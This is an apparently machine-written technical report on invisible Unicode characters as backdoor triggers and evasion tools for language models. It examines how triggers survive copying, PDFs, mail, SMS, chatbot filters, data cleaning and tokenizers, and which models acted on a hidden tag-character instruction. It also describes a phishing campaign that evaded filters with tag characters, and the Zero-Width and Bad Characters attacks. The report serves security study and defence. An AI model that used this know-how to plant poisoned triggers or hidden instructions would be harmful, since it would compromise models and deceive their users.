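This would expose most hidden messages. A message in tag characters and most of a file encoded as a string of selectors would become rows of boxes. The binary messages in Graves's experiments, which used two zero-width characters as 0 and 1, would show a box wherever a digit repeated.

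A single-character trigger could escape the rule. One zero width space in the middle of "ideas" meets none of the criteria. Neither does one selector after the "e", because Unicode might one day define a special form for that combination, and the proposal tells software to hide the selector in the meantime. Two zero width spaces or two selectors together would be misplaced, so the rule would mainly restrict the longer triggers that an attacker might choose to make guessing harder.

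The change was intended for Unicode 18.0, planned for September 2026. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026), a preliminary summary of that version, lists new definitions and requirements for variation selectors but does not mention a rule for other misplaced characters. Display software would also have to change. HarfBuzz's hiding step checks whether each character is default-ignorable but does not check its neighbours, so it would hide a misplaced joiner just as it hides a correctly placed one.

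## What survives copying, pasting, posting and file conversion

An invisible trigger has to arrive intact twice, first in the training data as part of poisoned examples and later in the finished model's input as part of a message. Either time, it may pass through web pages, PDFs, clipboards, mail servers and chat windows. Any of these can drop the character, and nobody looking at the text will notice.

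Losing the invisible character on the way into the training data weakens the backdoor. If an attacker poisons 1% of the training examples and half of those lose the character, the effective poisoning rate falls to 0.5%, which may still be enough. In a dirty-label attack, the examples that lost the character become ordinary mislabelled examples, which can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. If a message loses the character on the way to the trained model, it becomes a clean input and the backdoor doesn't activate. An attacker who trains the model and then publishes it can put the poisoned examples straight into training, so only this second kind of loss matters.

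The character also has to take the same form in the training data and in the message meant to trigger the backdoor. Programs often replace an invisible character with an escape, a string of visible characters that stands for it. The zero width space (U+200B) is written `&#8203;` in HTML and `\u200b` in many programming languages. If a scraper saves the escape into the training data without decoding it, the model learns to respond to a visible string of six or seven characters, and a real zero width space in a later message may have no effect.

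### What a clipboard carries

When someone copies text, the source program usually puts several versions of it on the clipboard, and the receiving program picks the one it can use best.

The simplest version of copied text is plain text, which in Unicode is a list of code points with no formatting. This format doesn't force programs to drop invisible characters. Windows also offers older programs a plain-text version limited to a "code page", a character set much smaller than Unicode. The Western European code page includes the soft hyphen but not the zero width space, so a zero width space typically turns into a question mark or disappears. The Arabic code page includes the zero width joiner and non-joiner.

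When a user copies text, web browsers and word processors also put an HTML version on the clipboard, which preserves headings, links and fonts. Invisible characters can appear in the HTML directly or as escapes, which the receiving program turns back into characters. But for compatibility with old web pages, HTML's rules turn most numeric escapes for the control codes U+0080 to U+009F into the characters that Windows once assigned to those numbers. The escape for U+0085, for example, produces a visible ellipsis.

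Rich Text Format, an older word-processor format, writes most characters outside basic English as a 16-bit number, followed by a substitute for programs that can't read the number. Sixteen bits are too few for a tag character or a supplementary variation selector, so each of those needs two numbers in a row. A program that handles the two numbers separately can damage the character.

"Paste without formatting" removes fonts and colours but keeps invisible characters, because they are part of the text.

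Software that deleted invisible characters by default would also damage ordinary writing. Standard Persian spelling, for example, requires zero-width non-joiners, and *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,739 of them in about a thousand Persian sentences.

The same study contains a result that is easy to misread as evidence about clipboards. It measures watermarks made of invisible characters and look-alike letters in 40 language varieties. After copying and pasting, a detector needs about 2 code points of English to recognize the watermark but 93 of Lao. However, Nemecek and colleagues did not copy and paste anything to get these figures. They modelled the operation as a light normalization followed by the deletion of every zero-width character, and describe this as the pessimistic case because some tools keep those characters. The Lao figure is high because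 Lao has few look-alike letters, so little of the watermark remains once the invisible characters have gone. It says nothing about how often real clipboards delete them. (Normalization alone left all four of the study's zero-width characters in place.)

### Web pages and PDFs

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* measures how many of the 130 control and format characters that passed its display test could be recovered after being sent through PDFs, websites and chatbots.

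| Where the text went | How the researchers got it back | Recovered, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | extraction by a program | 20 |
| PDF | copying from Evince, a Linux viewer | 20 |
| PDF | copying from Gmail's viewer | 20 |
| PDF | copying from Chrome | 19 |
| PDF | copying from Acrobat Reader | 6 |
| PDF | copying from Firefox | 0 |
| Wikipedia and GitHub | copying, or reading the page source | 130 |
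| Reddit | copying | 130 |
| Reddit | reading the page source | 130, all escaped |
| LinkedIn | copying | 130 |
| LinkedIn | reading the page source | 130, of which 105 escaped |
| DeepSeek | reply to typed text or a text file | 130 |
| Le Chat | reply to typed text | 130 |
| Le Chat | reply to a text file | 130, all escaped |
| ChatGPT | reply to typed text | 32 |
| ChatGPT | reply to a text file | 33 |

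None of the four websites removed the invisible characters, but Reddit and LinkedIn write them as escapes in the HTML source. A browser converts the escapes back into characters before anyone copies the text. A scraper that interprets HTML properly does the same, so the characters end up in the training set, but a scraper that saves the raw source keeps the escapes instead.

PDFs lost most of the characters because a PDF page stores text as instructions to draw glyphs from a font, often with a separate table that records which code points the glyphs stand for. A character with no glyph in the font may never enter the file. The researchers made their PDFs with ReportLab, a Python library, and 20 characters came through with DejaVu Sans but only 2 with Helvetica. Acrobat Reader and Firefox also lost characters that a program could still extract from the same file.

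*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* reports a very different result for PDFs. The researchers hid 256 bytes of tag characters in an assignment brief, sent it through channels that students use, and copied it out again. They counted a channel as safe if the hidden text came back identical in at least 95% of trials.

| Channel | Did the tag characters survive? |
|---|---|
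| Plain text, Markdown, HTML and JSON | yes |
| Gmail and Outlook | yes |
| Microsoft Word and Google Docs | yes |
| PDF with exported text | yes |
| Notion, Slack and Discord | yes |
| Canvas, Blackboard and Moodle, used for teaching | yes |
| Posts on X | no |
| Apple Notes, in certain iOS versions | no |

The 130 characters in the provenance study probably include all 97 tag characters, since tags have no visible shape and would pass a display test for invisibility. If so, at least 77 tags were lost in its PDFs, and tags do not simply survive PDFs better than other invisible characters. The software that wrote the files more likely explains why tags survive in some PDFs and not others. A word processor can switch to another font when the first one lacks a character, or record the original text alongside the glyphs, while a short script that uses one font may do neither. An attacker who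 publishes poisoned PDFs controls how they are made but not how other people's programs will read them, so an ordinary web page is a more reliable carrier.

A channel fails the test if it damages any part of the hidden text, so a pass is good evidence that a single tag character would survive too. A failure is weaker evidence that a single character would be lost, particularly for Apple Notes. The paper's table lists the app among channels that lose the hidden text in most trials, but its text describes the loss as occasional.

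### Text messages

The standard alphabet for SMS has no zero width space, so a phone that sends one normally switches the whole message to a 16-bit encoding, which reduces the limit from 160 characters to 70. A 100-character message then goes out in two parts. The sender may notice this on the character counter or the bill, but the recipient's phone rejoins the parts.

Salman and colleagues tested delivery by sending ten messages of each type over SMS, and ten more over RCS, its internet-based successor, to each of two phones, a Samsung and an iPhone. They report that all 40 messages containing invisible characters survived. Messages with a right-to-left override did not, because the sending app corrupted the override while the researchers were composing the message.

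This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers judged survival by reading the messages on the phones, and a message looks the same with or without its zero width space. The test shows that the messages arrived without visible damage, but confirming that the characters arrived would require comparing the code points at both ends.

### Mail

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a large phishing email campaign that advertised business loans. The senders put an invisible tag character, U+E0020, in the middle of words such as "funding" so that filters searching for those words would not find them. The campaign did not involve a backdoor.

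Microsoft found the campaign with a search rule it had built to catch instructions meant for AI assistants and hidden from people. The rule looks for tag characters but ignores the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. It matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on February 26 and stayed high until mid-May.

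Most of the messages passed through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service that rewrites the links in every message to count clicks. The tag characters were still there when the mail reached Microsoft's filters. The figures can't be used to calculate a survival rate, because a message that had lost its tag characters would not have matched the rule or been counted.

They also don't show how many messages people received, since Microsoft's other checks, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages. How much this filtering matters to someone planting a trigger depends on the target. A backdoored spam filter reads a message before it is delivered, so the trigger only has to reach the filter, but a backdoored assistant that summarizes a person's inbox would see only what the filter let through.

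### Chatbot interfaces

A message typed into a chatbot passes through the company's software before it reaches the model, and that software may remove invisible characters. To test for this, *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* placed each invisible character between an "A" and a "B" and asked three free chatbots to repeat the text exactly.

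A character that comes back must have reached the model in some form, but a missing one could have been lost before the model read the text, while the model was copying it, or on the way back to the user. Only the first kind of loss would disable a trigger. ChatGPT's 32 characters are therefore the minimum number that reached the model.

ChatGPT's result for text files, 33, is 130 minus the 97 tags. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that ChatGPT removes the tags and keeps everything else. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* supports that reading. Its researchers hid an instruction in tag characters that told the model to end its reply with a fixed code. They gave each model four assignments three times, on or before July 31, 2026. The ratings also draw on company announcements and reports by other security researchers.

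| Model | Did the tags reach the model? | How often did it give the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 | yes | every time |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | yes | every time |
| GPT-5, latest version | no | never |
| Gemini 1.5, 2 and 3.x Pro | yes | every time |
| Grok 4 Fast | yes | every time |
| Qwen3 235B | yes | every time |
| Qwen2.5 72B | yes | never |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | yes | 1–49% of trials |
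| Mistral Codestral | yes | 1–49% of trials |
| Mistral Large and Medium | no | never |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Llama 4 Scout | no | never |

The middle column matters most for a trigger. Qwen2.5 received the hidden instruction and never followed it, but a backdoored version of the same model would not have to interpret an instruction, only receive the character that its training had linked to the payload.

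The researchers attribute GPT-5's result to a filter in front of the model, and the results for Llama and for Mistral Large and Medium to the tokenizer. When they tested newer products in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol also did not act on the hidden instruction, which is consistent with the same filter. The tags clearly reached Claude Opus 5, which warned the user that the message contained hidden characters and summarized their content instead of following the instruction.

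The two studies agree about DeepSeek but seem to contradict each other about Mistral, the company behind Le Chat. In the earlier study, Le Chat repeated all 130 characters, including tags, but the later study found that tags did not reach Mistral Large or Medium. Both studies used tags, so the type of character cannot explain the difference. However, the earlier study tested whichever model the Le Chat website was running at the time, while the later one tested specific models by name. Companies also change their filters without notice.

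None of these filters protects someone who downloads a backdoored model and runs it. The model receives whatever their software passes to it, and that software removes invisible characters only if someone has configured it to.

### Cleaning and rewriting of training data

Web text usually goes through a cleaning program before anyone trains a model on it. The provenance study reconstructed the cleaning steps behind six public training collections, reusing the original code where possible, and ran a sentence containing each of the 130 characters through them. Five of the six (C4, CCNet, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb) removed none of the characters. The sixth, the Pile, removed seven: U+FEFF and six deprecated format characters, U+206A to U+206F. Some of the programs also score text quality and may discard a whole document that contains odd characters, in which case the attacker would lose a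 poisoned example. Companies that train the largest models rarely publish their cleaning steps, so they may remove more than these programs do.

Rewriting the text is much more destructive. The same researchers altered 2,000 documents marked with their sequences of invisible characters and checked how many of the marks remained detectable. Changing every letter to lower case and adding random spelling mistakes had no effect. After half of the words were replaced with synonyms, 99.9% of the marks remained detectable. Random repetitions and deletions reduced this to 58.4%, although a one-character trigger should survive them more often than a long sequence does. No marks remained detectable after paraphrasing by a language model or translation into French or Russian and back. Their slides on the provenance study list paraphrasing and deliberate Unicode filtering as limits of the method.

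A chatbot can also remove invisible characters when it restates a text. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* reports 18 trials in which three models were asked to restate an assignment and the restatement was pasted into a new conversation. None of the restatements contained a tag character. If one AI system summarizes a document before passing it to another, the second system will probably not receive a trigger that was in the original.

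### Characters that few people have tested

Chen and colleagues used control codes for some of their triggers, but not all control codes can be kept in a Word file. Word files store text as XML, and XML 1.0, the usual version, forbids every control code from U+0000 to U+001F except tab, line feed and carriage return. A trigger made of BEL (U+0007) therefore can't be stored in a Word file as an ordinary character, but a zero width space or a Unicode tag character can.

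Variation selectors are the largest gap in the evidence. The provenance study covered only control and format characters, the classroom study used tags, and Nemecek and colleagues left selectors out of their totals. U+FE0F probably survives on most platforms, because people send it every day inside emoji and would notice if their coloured hearts turned into plain symbols. The 240 supplementary selectors are less certain to survive. They are mainly used to choose between forms of Chinese characters, so a service with few Chinese or Japanese users could delete them for years without complaints.

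## How tokenizers keep, split or delete invisible characters

Tokenizers lack display software's general rule for hiding default-ignorable characters, so whether an invisible trigger reaches the model depends on rules that developers wrote for other purposes, such as tidying up spaces and accents.

Most tokenizers keep nearly every character, because a model that writes text should be able to write anything people do. Without joiners, for example, a model could not spell Persian correctly or produce a family emoji. Models that only classify text don't have to reproduce it, so their tokenizers can discard more. Most invisible characters are deleted by the tokenizer of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that many text classifiers build on.

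### From text to token numbers

A tokenizer can process text in up to four stages:

1. Cleaning deletes or replaces characters that the developers consider useless.
2. Normalization rewrites equivalent spellings as the same code points.
3. Splitting cuts the text into rough pieces, such as words, which the last stage will not join together again.
4. Vocabulary lookup divides each piece into entries from the vocabulary and replaces each entry with its number.

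Three tokenizer designs are common. OpenAI's GPT models use byte-level byte-pair encoding (byte-level BPE), which builds its vocabulary from bytes. Google's T5 models, Llama 2 and the first Mistral model use SentencePiece, a Google program that works on characters and treats the space as one of them. BERT uses WordPiece, which assembles words from fragments.

| Stage | Byte-level BPE, as in GPT-2 | SentencePiece, as in T5 | WordPiece, as in BERT |
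|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | none | part of the normalization rules | deletes control and format characters |
| Normalization | none | a variant of NFKC | NFD and removal of accents, in lower-case models only |
| Splitting | separates letters, digits, other symbols and spaces | marks each space with a symbol | cuts at spaces and punctuation |
| Vocabulary lookup | merges bytes into longer entries | picks the most probable set of entries | takes the longest entry that fits |
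| A character missing from the vocabulary | becomes bytes | becomes an "unknown" token | makes the whole word unknown |

### Cleaning

BERT's cleaning removes control characters and turns every kind of white space into a plain space, according to *tokenizers 0.22.2*, the documentation for Hugging Face's tokenizer library. BERT's original code counts both control codes (category Cc) and format characters (Cf) as control characters, which is a wider definition than the Unicode Standard's. The exceptions are tab, line feed and carriage return, which become spaces.

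This step deletes the zero width space, both joiners, the word joiner, the soft hyphen, the direction marks and all the tag characters. It turns "ideas" with U+200B after the "e" into plain "ideas", so it would remove a trigger like the one in *BadNL*.

The lower-case versions of BERT delete variation selectors. Their tokenizer applies the normalization form NFD, which separates "é" into an "e" and a combining accent, and then deletes every character in Unicode category Mn so that it treats "café" and "cafe" as the same word. That category includes all 260 variation selectors, the combining grapheme joiner and many Hindi vowel signs. The versions that keep capital letters normally skip this step, so variation selectors survive in them. The Hangul fillers survive in both because Unicode classes them as letters.

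These results depend on the software as well as the model. Hugging Face's library lets a developer separately turn on or off cleaning, accent removal and lower-casing. According to its documentation, TensorFlow's *text.FastBertNormalizer*, another version of BERT's cleaning, replaces control characters with white space instead of deleting them. If it counts U+200B as a control character, as BERT's original code does, the altered "ideas" becomes "ide as".

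A model trained with one of these programs could therefore receive different tokens when run with the other. A backdoor trained to respond to "ide as" would not activate on "ideas".

### Normalization

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes how to produce Unicode's four normalization forms. A program first decomposes each character that has a listed decomposition, then puts combining marks in a fixed order. For two of the forms, it then recombines letters and marks where Unicode has a single character for the pair.

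NFD splits "é" into two code points, while NFC does the same and then recombines them into one. NFKD and NFKC work like NFD and NFC but also apply "compatibility" decompositions, which remove differences of style. For example, they turn a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5 and the single character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i".

Normalization doesn't change a zero width space or a variation selector, because neither has a decomposition and Unicode gives both a combining class of zero, which exempts them from reordering. Normalization alone therefore removed none of the zero-width characters that Nemecek and colleagues studied. The web standards body W3C warns in its *Character Model for the World Wide Web* that two strings can look identical and still differ after NFKC.

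An invisible character can change how normalization treats its neighbours. NFC turns an "e" followed by a combining acute accent into a single "é". If a zero width joiner is between them, it blocks the combination, and NFC leaves all three characters unchanged. The tokenizer then receives an "e", a joiner and a combining accent, which it may encode quite differently from "é".

The operation that does delete these characters has a similar name, NFKC_Casefold. The Unicode Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers, such as the names of variables in a program, without regard to capital letters. For a text made of the characters $x_1$ to $x_n$, it works as follows:

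$$\text{toNFKC\_Casefold}(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n) = \text{NFC}\big(f(x_1)\,f(x_2) \ldots f(x_n)\big)$$

Here $f$ replaces each character with its entry in a published table. It normally changes a capital letter to lowercase, and it deletes default-ignorable characters.

| Character | NFC and NFD | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+200B zero width space | unchanged | unchanged | deleted |
| U+FE0F variation selector | unchanged | unchanged | deleted |
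| U+E0041 tag character | unchanged | unchanged | deleted |
| U+3164 Hangul filler | unchanged | becomes U+1160, another filler | deleted |
| U+2004 space of a different width | unchanged | becomes an ordinary space | becomes an ordinary space |
| U+0005 ENQ | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC would erase the English watermark of Sato and colleagues, which consists of spaces like the one in the U+2004 row. Even NFKC_Casefold leaves control codes alone, as the ENQ row shows, because they are not default-ignorable. The Unicode Consortium reserves the right to change which characters are default-ignorable, so the same text could normalize differently under different versions of the standard. It guarantees stable results only for text made of the characters that ordinary identifiers use.

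NFKC_Casefold would be a poor choice for a general-purpose language model because it removes capital letters, which the model needs. It would also damage text in some languages. W3C gives the example of two Persian words, meaning "alone" and "bodies", whose spellings differ only by a zero-width non-joiner. NFKC_Casefold deletes that character, which makes the two words identical.

### SentencePiece's default rules

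By default, SentencePiece first applies its own variant of NFKC, which has extra rules for spaces. Developers originally wrote these rules for neural machine translation (NMT). *Class NmtNormalizer* describes a version for the game engine Unity that removes control characters and converts white space and various special characters to ordinary spaces. In common implementations, the special characters include U+200B to U+200F (the zero width space, non-joiner and joiner, and two direction marks) and U+FEFF.

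Under these rules, the altered "ideas" becomes "ide as", as if someone had typed a space in the middle. A model can learn that pattern as a trigger, but a user who accidentally types "ide as" will then set off the same backdoor.

The character's position matters too, because SentencePiece's default rules also remove redundant spaces. A zero width space at the end of a word becomes an extra space and is removed. An attacker who always put the character between words would train the model on examples with no trigger.

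SentencePiece's nfkc_cf option combines NFKC with ordinary case folding. Despite its similar name, it omits the step in NFKC_Casefold that deletes default-ignorable characters. The identity option turns normalization off. Llama 2 and the first Mistral model use it, so U+200B reaches their vocabulary lookup intact.

SentencePiece stores its rules inside the model file. An attacker who publishes a backdoored model usually supplies the tokenizer too, and can make sure that its rules keep the trigger. If the attacker only contributes poisoned data, the attack depends on whether the victim's tokenizer keeps the trigger.

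### Splitting

GPT-2's tokenizer first splits text into separate runs of letters, digits, white space and other symbols. Despite its name, the zero width space (U+200B) is not white space in Unicode, nor is it a letter or digit, so the tokenizer groups it with the other symbols. Inserting it after the "e" in "ideas" splits the word into "ide", the zero width space and "as". The tokenizer then merges bytes only within each piece, so it cannot rejoin "ide" and "as".

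Later OpenAI tokenizers split the same text differently. GPT-4's rule allows one symbol to stay attached to the front of the letters after it, which keeps a space with the word that follows. The rule treats a zero width space the same way, so "ideas" with one after the "e" splits into "ide" and the zero width space with "as". GPT-4o's rule also allows combining marks inside a word, so a variation selector after the "e" leaves the word in one piece, while a zero width space there still splits it in two.

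SentencePiece replaces each space with a visible marker and then treats the text as one long string, so it does not need to find words first. Microsoft's code for running such tokenizers normalizes the text, then marks the spaces, then splits the result into vocabulary entries. A character that normalization turns into a space therefore gets the same marker as an original space.

### Vocabulary lookup

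A byte-level BPE vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring entries that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. To split new text into tokens, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

Suppose that a very small tokenizer has learned four merges:

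1. "a" and "s" make "as"
2. "i" and "d" make "id"
3. "e" and "as" make "eas"
4. "id" and "eas" make "ideas".

The plain word goes through all four merges and ends as one token. With a zero width space after the "e", the first two merges still work, but the third fails because the "e" and "as" are now in different pieces. The fourth fails too because it needs the result of the third. The tokenizer is left with six tokens instead of one: "id", "e", the three bytes of U+200B, and "as". Three of the five extra tokens come from the invisible character, and the other two come from splitting the word.

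SentencePiece's usual method, called Unigram, has no list of merges. It gives every vocabulary entry a probability $p$ and chooses the division of the text, $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k$, with the largest product:

$$p(s_1) \times p(s_2) \times \cdots \times p(s_k)$$

If "ideas" has a probability of 1 in 10,000, "ide" 1 in 100,000 and "as" 1 in 1,000, the tokenizer chooses the whole word, because the probabilities of the two parts multiply to only 1 in 100 million. Once normalization has put a space in the middle, the tokenizer can no longer choose "ideas" and has to use entries for "ide" and "as".

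WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, then does the same with what remains until the word is used up. It marks every fragment after the first as a continuation. If BERT's cleaning has already deleted the zero width space, WordPiece receives the ordinary word and produces the ordinary token.

The table compares the results, assuming vocabularies that contain the entries it uses. An underscore stands for SentencePiece's space marker.

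| Tokenizer | "ideas" | "ideas" with U+200B after the "e" |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE with the four merges above | ideas | id, e, E2, 80, 8B, as |
| SentencePiece with default rules | _ideas | _ide, _as |
| SentencePiece with no normalization, using bytes for missing characters | _ideas | _ide, E2, 80, 8B, as |
| WordPiece with BERT's cleaning | ideas | ideas |

In three of these four cases, the model doesn't receive its usual token for "ideas" and has to infer the word from fragments. A backdoor could respond to the zero width space, to the unusual fragments, or to both. U+200B may take fewer than three tokens in practice, because a vocabulary can contain two or all three of its bytes as a single entry.

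### The unknown token

Older tokenizers often had no way to represent a character or word missing from their vocabulary. According to Pajola and Conti, the tokenizer can either drop the item or replace it with a special token that means "unknown". In their example, "Liam meets Noel", both names become the same token if neither is in the vocabulary, so the input to a translation program no longer shows who met whom.

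If a tokenizer's vocabulary consists of whole words, one zero-width character can make a familiar word unknown, because the altered spelling is not in the vocabulary. WordPiece splits words into fragments, but it still replaces the entire word with the unknown token if it reaches a character that no entry matches. For example, a supplementary variation selector in "ideas" could have this effect in a version of BERT that keeps capitals.

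An attacker can still train a model to respond to the unknown token, but any other unknown item produces the same token. This raises the accidental activation rate, since *p* is now the share of clean inputs that contain any unknown item in a similar position. In an English model with a small vocabulary, emoji, Chinese characters or rare symbols might activate the backdoor.

Byte-level BPE avoids the problem because its vocabulary already contains every possible byte. SentencePiece's byte fallback option splits a character missing from the vocabulary into bytes and gives each byte its own token. With either method, different invisible characters remain distinguishable, although some share most of their bytes. The tag characters for "A" and "B", F3 A0 81 81 and F3 A0 81 82, differ only in the last byte.

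### Ten tokenizers and 130 characters

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* measured how ten tokenizers treat the 130 control and format characters that had passed its display test. The researchers first tokenized each character by itself to see whether it produced any token. They then put it between an "A" and a space and counted the extra tokens. The table gives the number of characters in each group.

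| Tokenizer | No extra token | 1 extra | 2 extra | 3 extra | 4 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, OPT and GPT-Neo (each) | 0 | 2 | 21 | 12 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (shared) | 0 | 4 | 20 | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 11 | 13 | 42 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 105 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 105 |
| T5-small | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-small | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

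RoBERTa, OPT and GPT-Neo have identical results because all three use GPT-2's vocabulary. The study groups Mistral and OpenLLaMA with the byte-level tokenizers, but these two models use SentencePiece with byte fallback, which has nearly the same effect on rare characters.

Outside the two T5 tokenizers, every character added at least one token, and between 81% and 98% of the characters added three or four. A character's length in UTF-8 explains most of this. Tags take four bytes, so they take four tokens unless the vocabulary has an entry for a sequence of those bytes. The zero-width non-joiner takes three bytes, E2 80 8C, and shares the first two with the curly apostrophe, E2 80 99. Because curly apostrophes are so common, GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry for those two bytes, and the non-joiner needs at most two tokens.

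A larger vocabulary does not always encode invisible characters in fewer tokens. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 200,000 entries and GPT-4's has about 100,000, yet 64 of the characters took four tokens each in GPT-4o and none did in GPT-4. The developers were not trying to make tag characters compact, and merges depend on which sequences were frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary.

Variation selectors were not among the 130. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how six tokenizers handle the 256 selectors in the two main blocks. More than 90% of the selectors took three tokens each in Llama 3.1's tokenizer and four each in the other five.

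The researchers report that T5-small ignored six characters, and they conclude that in Flan-T5-small six characters merged with the preceding "A" into a single token. Both results may have a simpler explanation in SentencePiece's default rules, which turn exactly six of the characters (U+200B to U+200F and U+FEFF) into spaces. In the test, each character stood just before a real space, so the two spaces would collapse into one and add no token. If this is right, the same characters would have had an effect in the middle of a word.

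The other 124 characters added exactly one token each in both T5 tokenizers, whether they take two bytes or four. This appears to be the unknown token, because T5's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries drawn from English, French, German and Romanian text and is unlikely to contain 97 tag characters. If so, any group of four invisible characters would give T5 the same input, since SentencePiece merges a run of unknown characters into a single unknown token.

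The provenance study concludes that tokenizers consistently recognize invisible characters. This is true of the byte-based tokenizers, including those of the Llama 2 and Mistral models in the study's main experiments. For T5, the conclusion probably means only that the model can detect something unfamiliar.

The same doubt applies to a comparison with emoji. The researchers report that about 22% of invisible characters and 21% of 1,376 emoji added exactly one token, and conclude that tokenizers handle emoji no more efficiently than invisible characters. In the table, 286 of the 1,300 results for invisible characters (22%) are single tokens, but 248 of them come from the two T5 tokenizers. Without those tokenizers, the share falls to under 4%. If T5 also treats most emoji as unknown, the two percentages are similar mainly because both kinds of character are missing from its vocabulary.

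These measurements also cast doubt on the classroom study's explanation that the tokenizer kept tag characters from reaching Llama 3 and Mistral's larger models. Llama 3's byte-level tokenizer has an entry for every byte in a tag and no rule for dropping any of them. Mistral 7B's tokenizer kept all 130 characters in the provenance study, probably including the tags. Either the software in front of these models removed the tags, or the models received them and, like Qwen2.5, did not act on them. In the second case, a trigger made of tags could still work.

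## What attacks on untampered models show about poisoning

An invisible character can change a model's answer even if nobody has tampered with the model, because it can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Attackers use this for evasion, altering an input so that an ordinary model gets it wrong. Much of the published evidence about invisible characters comes from evasion attacks, and only some of it applies to backdoors.

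Attackers used this trick before researchers studied it. Pajola and Conti cite a phishing method that a security company discovered in 2018. The senders put zero-width characters in the middle of malicious web addresses, and Microsoft's Office 365 filters failed to recognize the addresses.

### The Zero-Width attack

Pajola and Conti's own attack follows a fixed rule. A free sentiment program picks out the negative words in a sentence, and a script inserts characters from their set of 24 into those words. One version puts a single character in the middle of each negative word, and the other puts one between each pair of adjacent letters.

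They also entered "I wanna kill you" into Google Translate with invisible characters in it, and the Italian translation was "ti voglio bene", or "I love you". The page's character counter showed 31 for a sentence of 16 characters, which fits one invisible character in each of the 15 gaps between characters. They had not aimed for that translation and had no way to choose it.

To find out which models were most vulnerable, Pajola and Conti trained several sentiment classifiers on tweets, altered about 75,000 negative tweets, and counted how many each classifier labelled positive. Four of the classifiers were recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one unit at a time. They differed in unit size and in how they handled units missing from the vocabulary.

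| Unit | Missing units | Unaltered tweets | One character per negative word | One between every two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | become "unknown" | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Word | dropped | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Character | become "unknown" | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Character | dropped | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

One invisible character is enough to make a word-based classifier lose the whole word, so adding more does no further damage. A character-based classifier still receives the letters, but each unknown token between them adds noise. The last classifier drops the invisible characters, and the attack fails. (Dropping them should have left its error rate at 5.3%. The fall to 3.7% suggests that the script changed something else too, such as the spacing.)

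Pajola and Conti then sent 1,094 hateful tweets to twelve commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The table gives the median scores for eleven of them. The similarity scores compare the output for the altered tweet with the output for the original, so a service that ignored the invisible characters would score 1.

| Service | What the score measures | Unaltered | One character per negative word | One between every two letters |
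|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | toxicity | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | offensiveness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Amazon Comprehend | negativity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | negativity | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding | negativity | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | negativity | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
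| IBM Tone Analyzer | similarity of the emotions found | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Amazon Translate | similarity of the translation | 1 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| IBM Language Translator | similarity of the translation | 1 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Google Translate | similarity of the translation | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft Translator | similarity of the translation | 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The twelfth service, IBM's Personality Insights, produces one personality profile from a collection of tweets. The heavier version of the attack pushed all five of its scores close to zero.

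Pajola and Conti count eleven of the twelve services as vulnerable and eight as strongly affected. Their threshold for "vulnerable" is low, since any change in the scores qualifies. Perspective still gave the typical altered tweet a toxicity score of at least 0.83, so a moderator who removed everything above 0.8 would have caught it. The sentiment services did much worse, and Microsoft's rated the typical hateful tweet as barely negative.

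### The search in *Bad Characters*

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, replaced the fixed rule with an automatic search. They also compared invisible characters with three other ways of changing stored text without visibly changing the picture:

- **Invisible characters:** the search could insert the zero width space, non-joiner and joiner, among others.
- **Homoglyphs:** it could replace a letter with a look-alike, such as a Latin "A" with a Cyrillic one.
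- **Reorderings:** direction characters could make the letters appear in their normal order although the file stores them in a different order.
- **Deletions:** it could add a character and then a backspace, which some software displays as nothing.

A budget limited each attack to between zero and five changes. One inserted invisible character counted as one change.

The researchers assumed an attacker who can send text to a model and see the output, but cannot look inside. Their search method, differential evolution, improves a group of random guesses by combining them:

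1. The program creates 32 candidates. Each is a list of numbers that encodes which changes to make and where.
2. It alters the sentence according to each candidate, sends the result to the model, and scores how far the output differs from the normal one.
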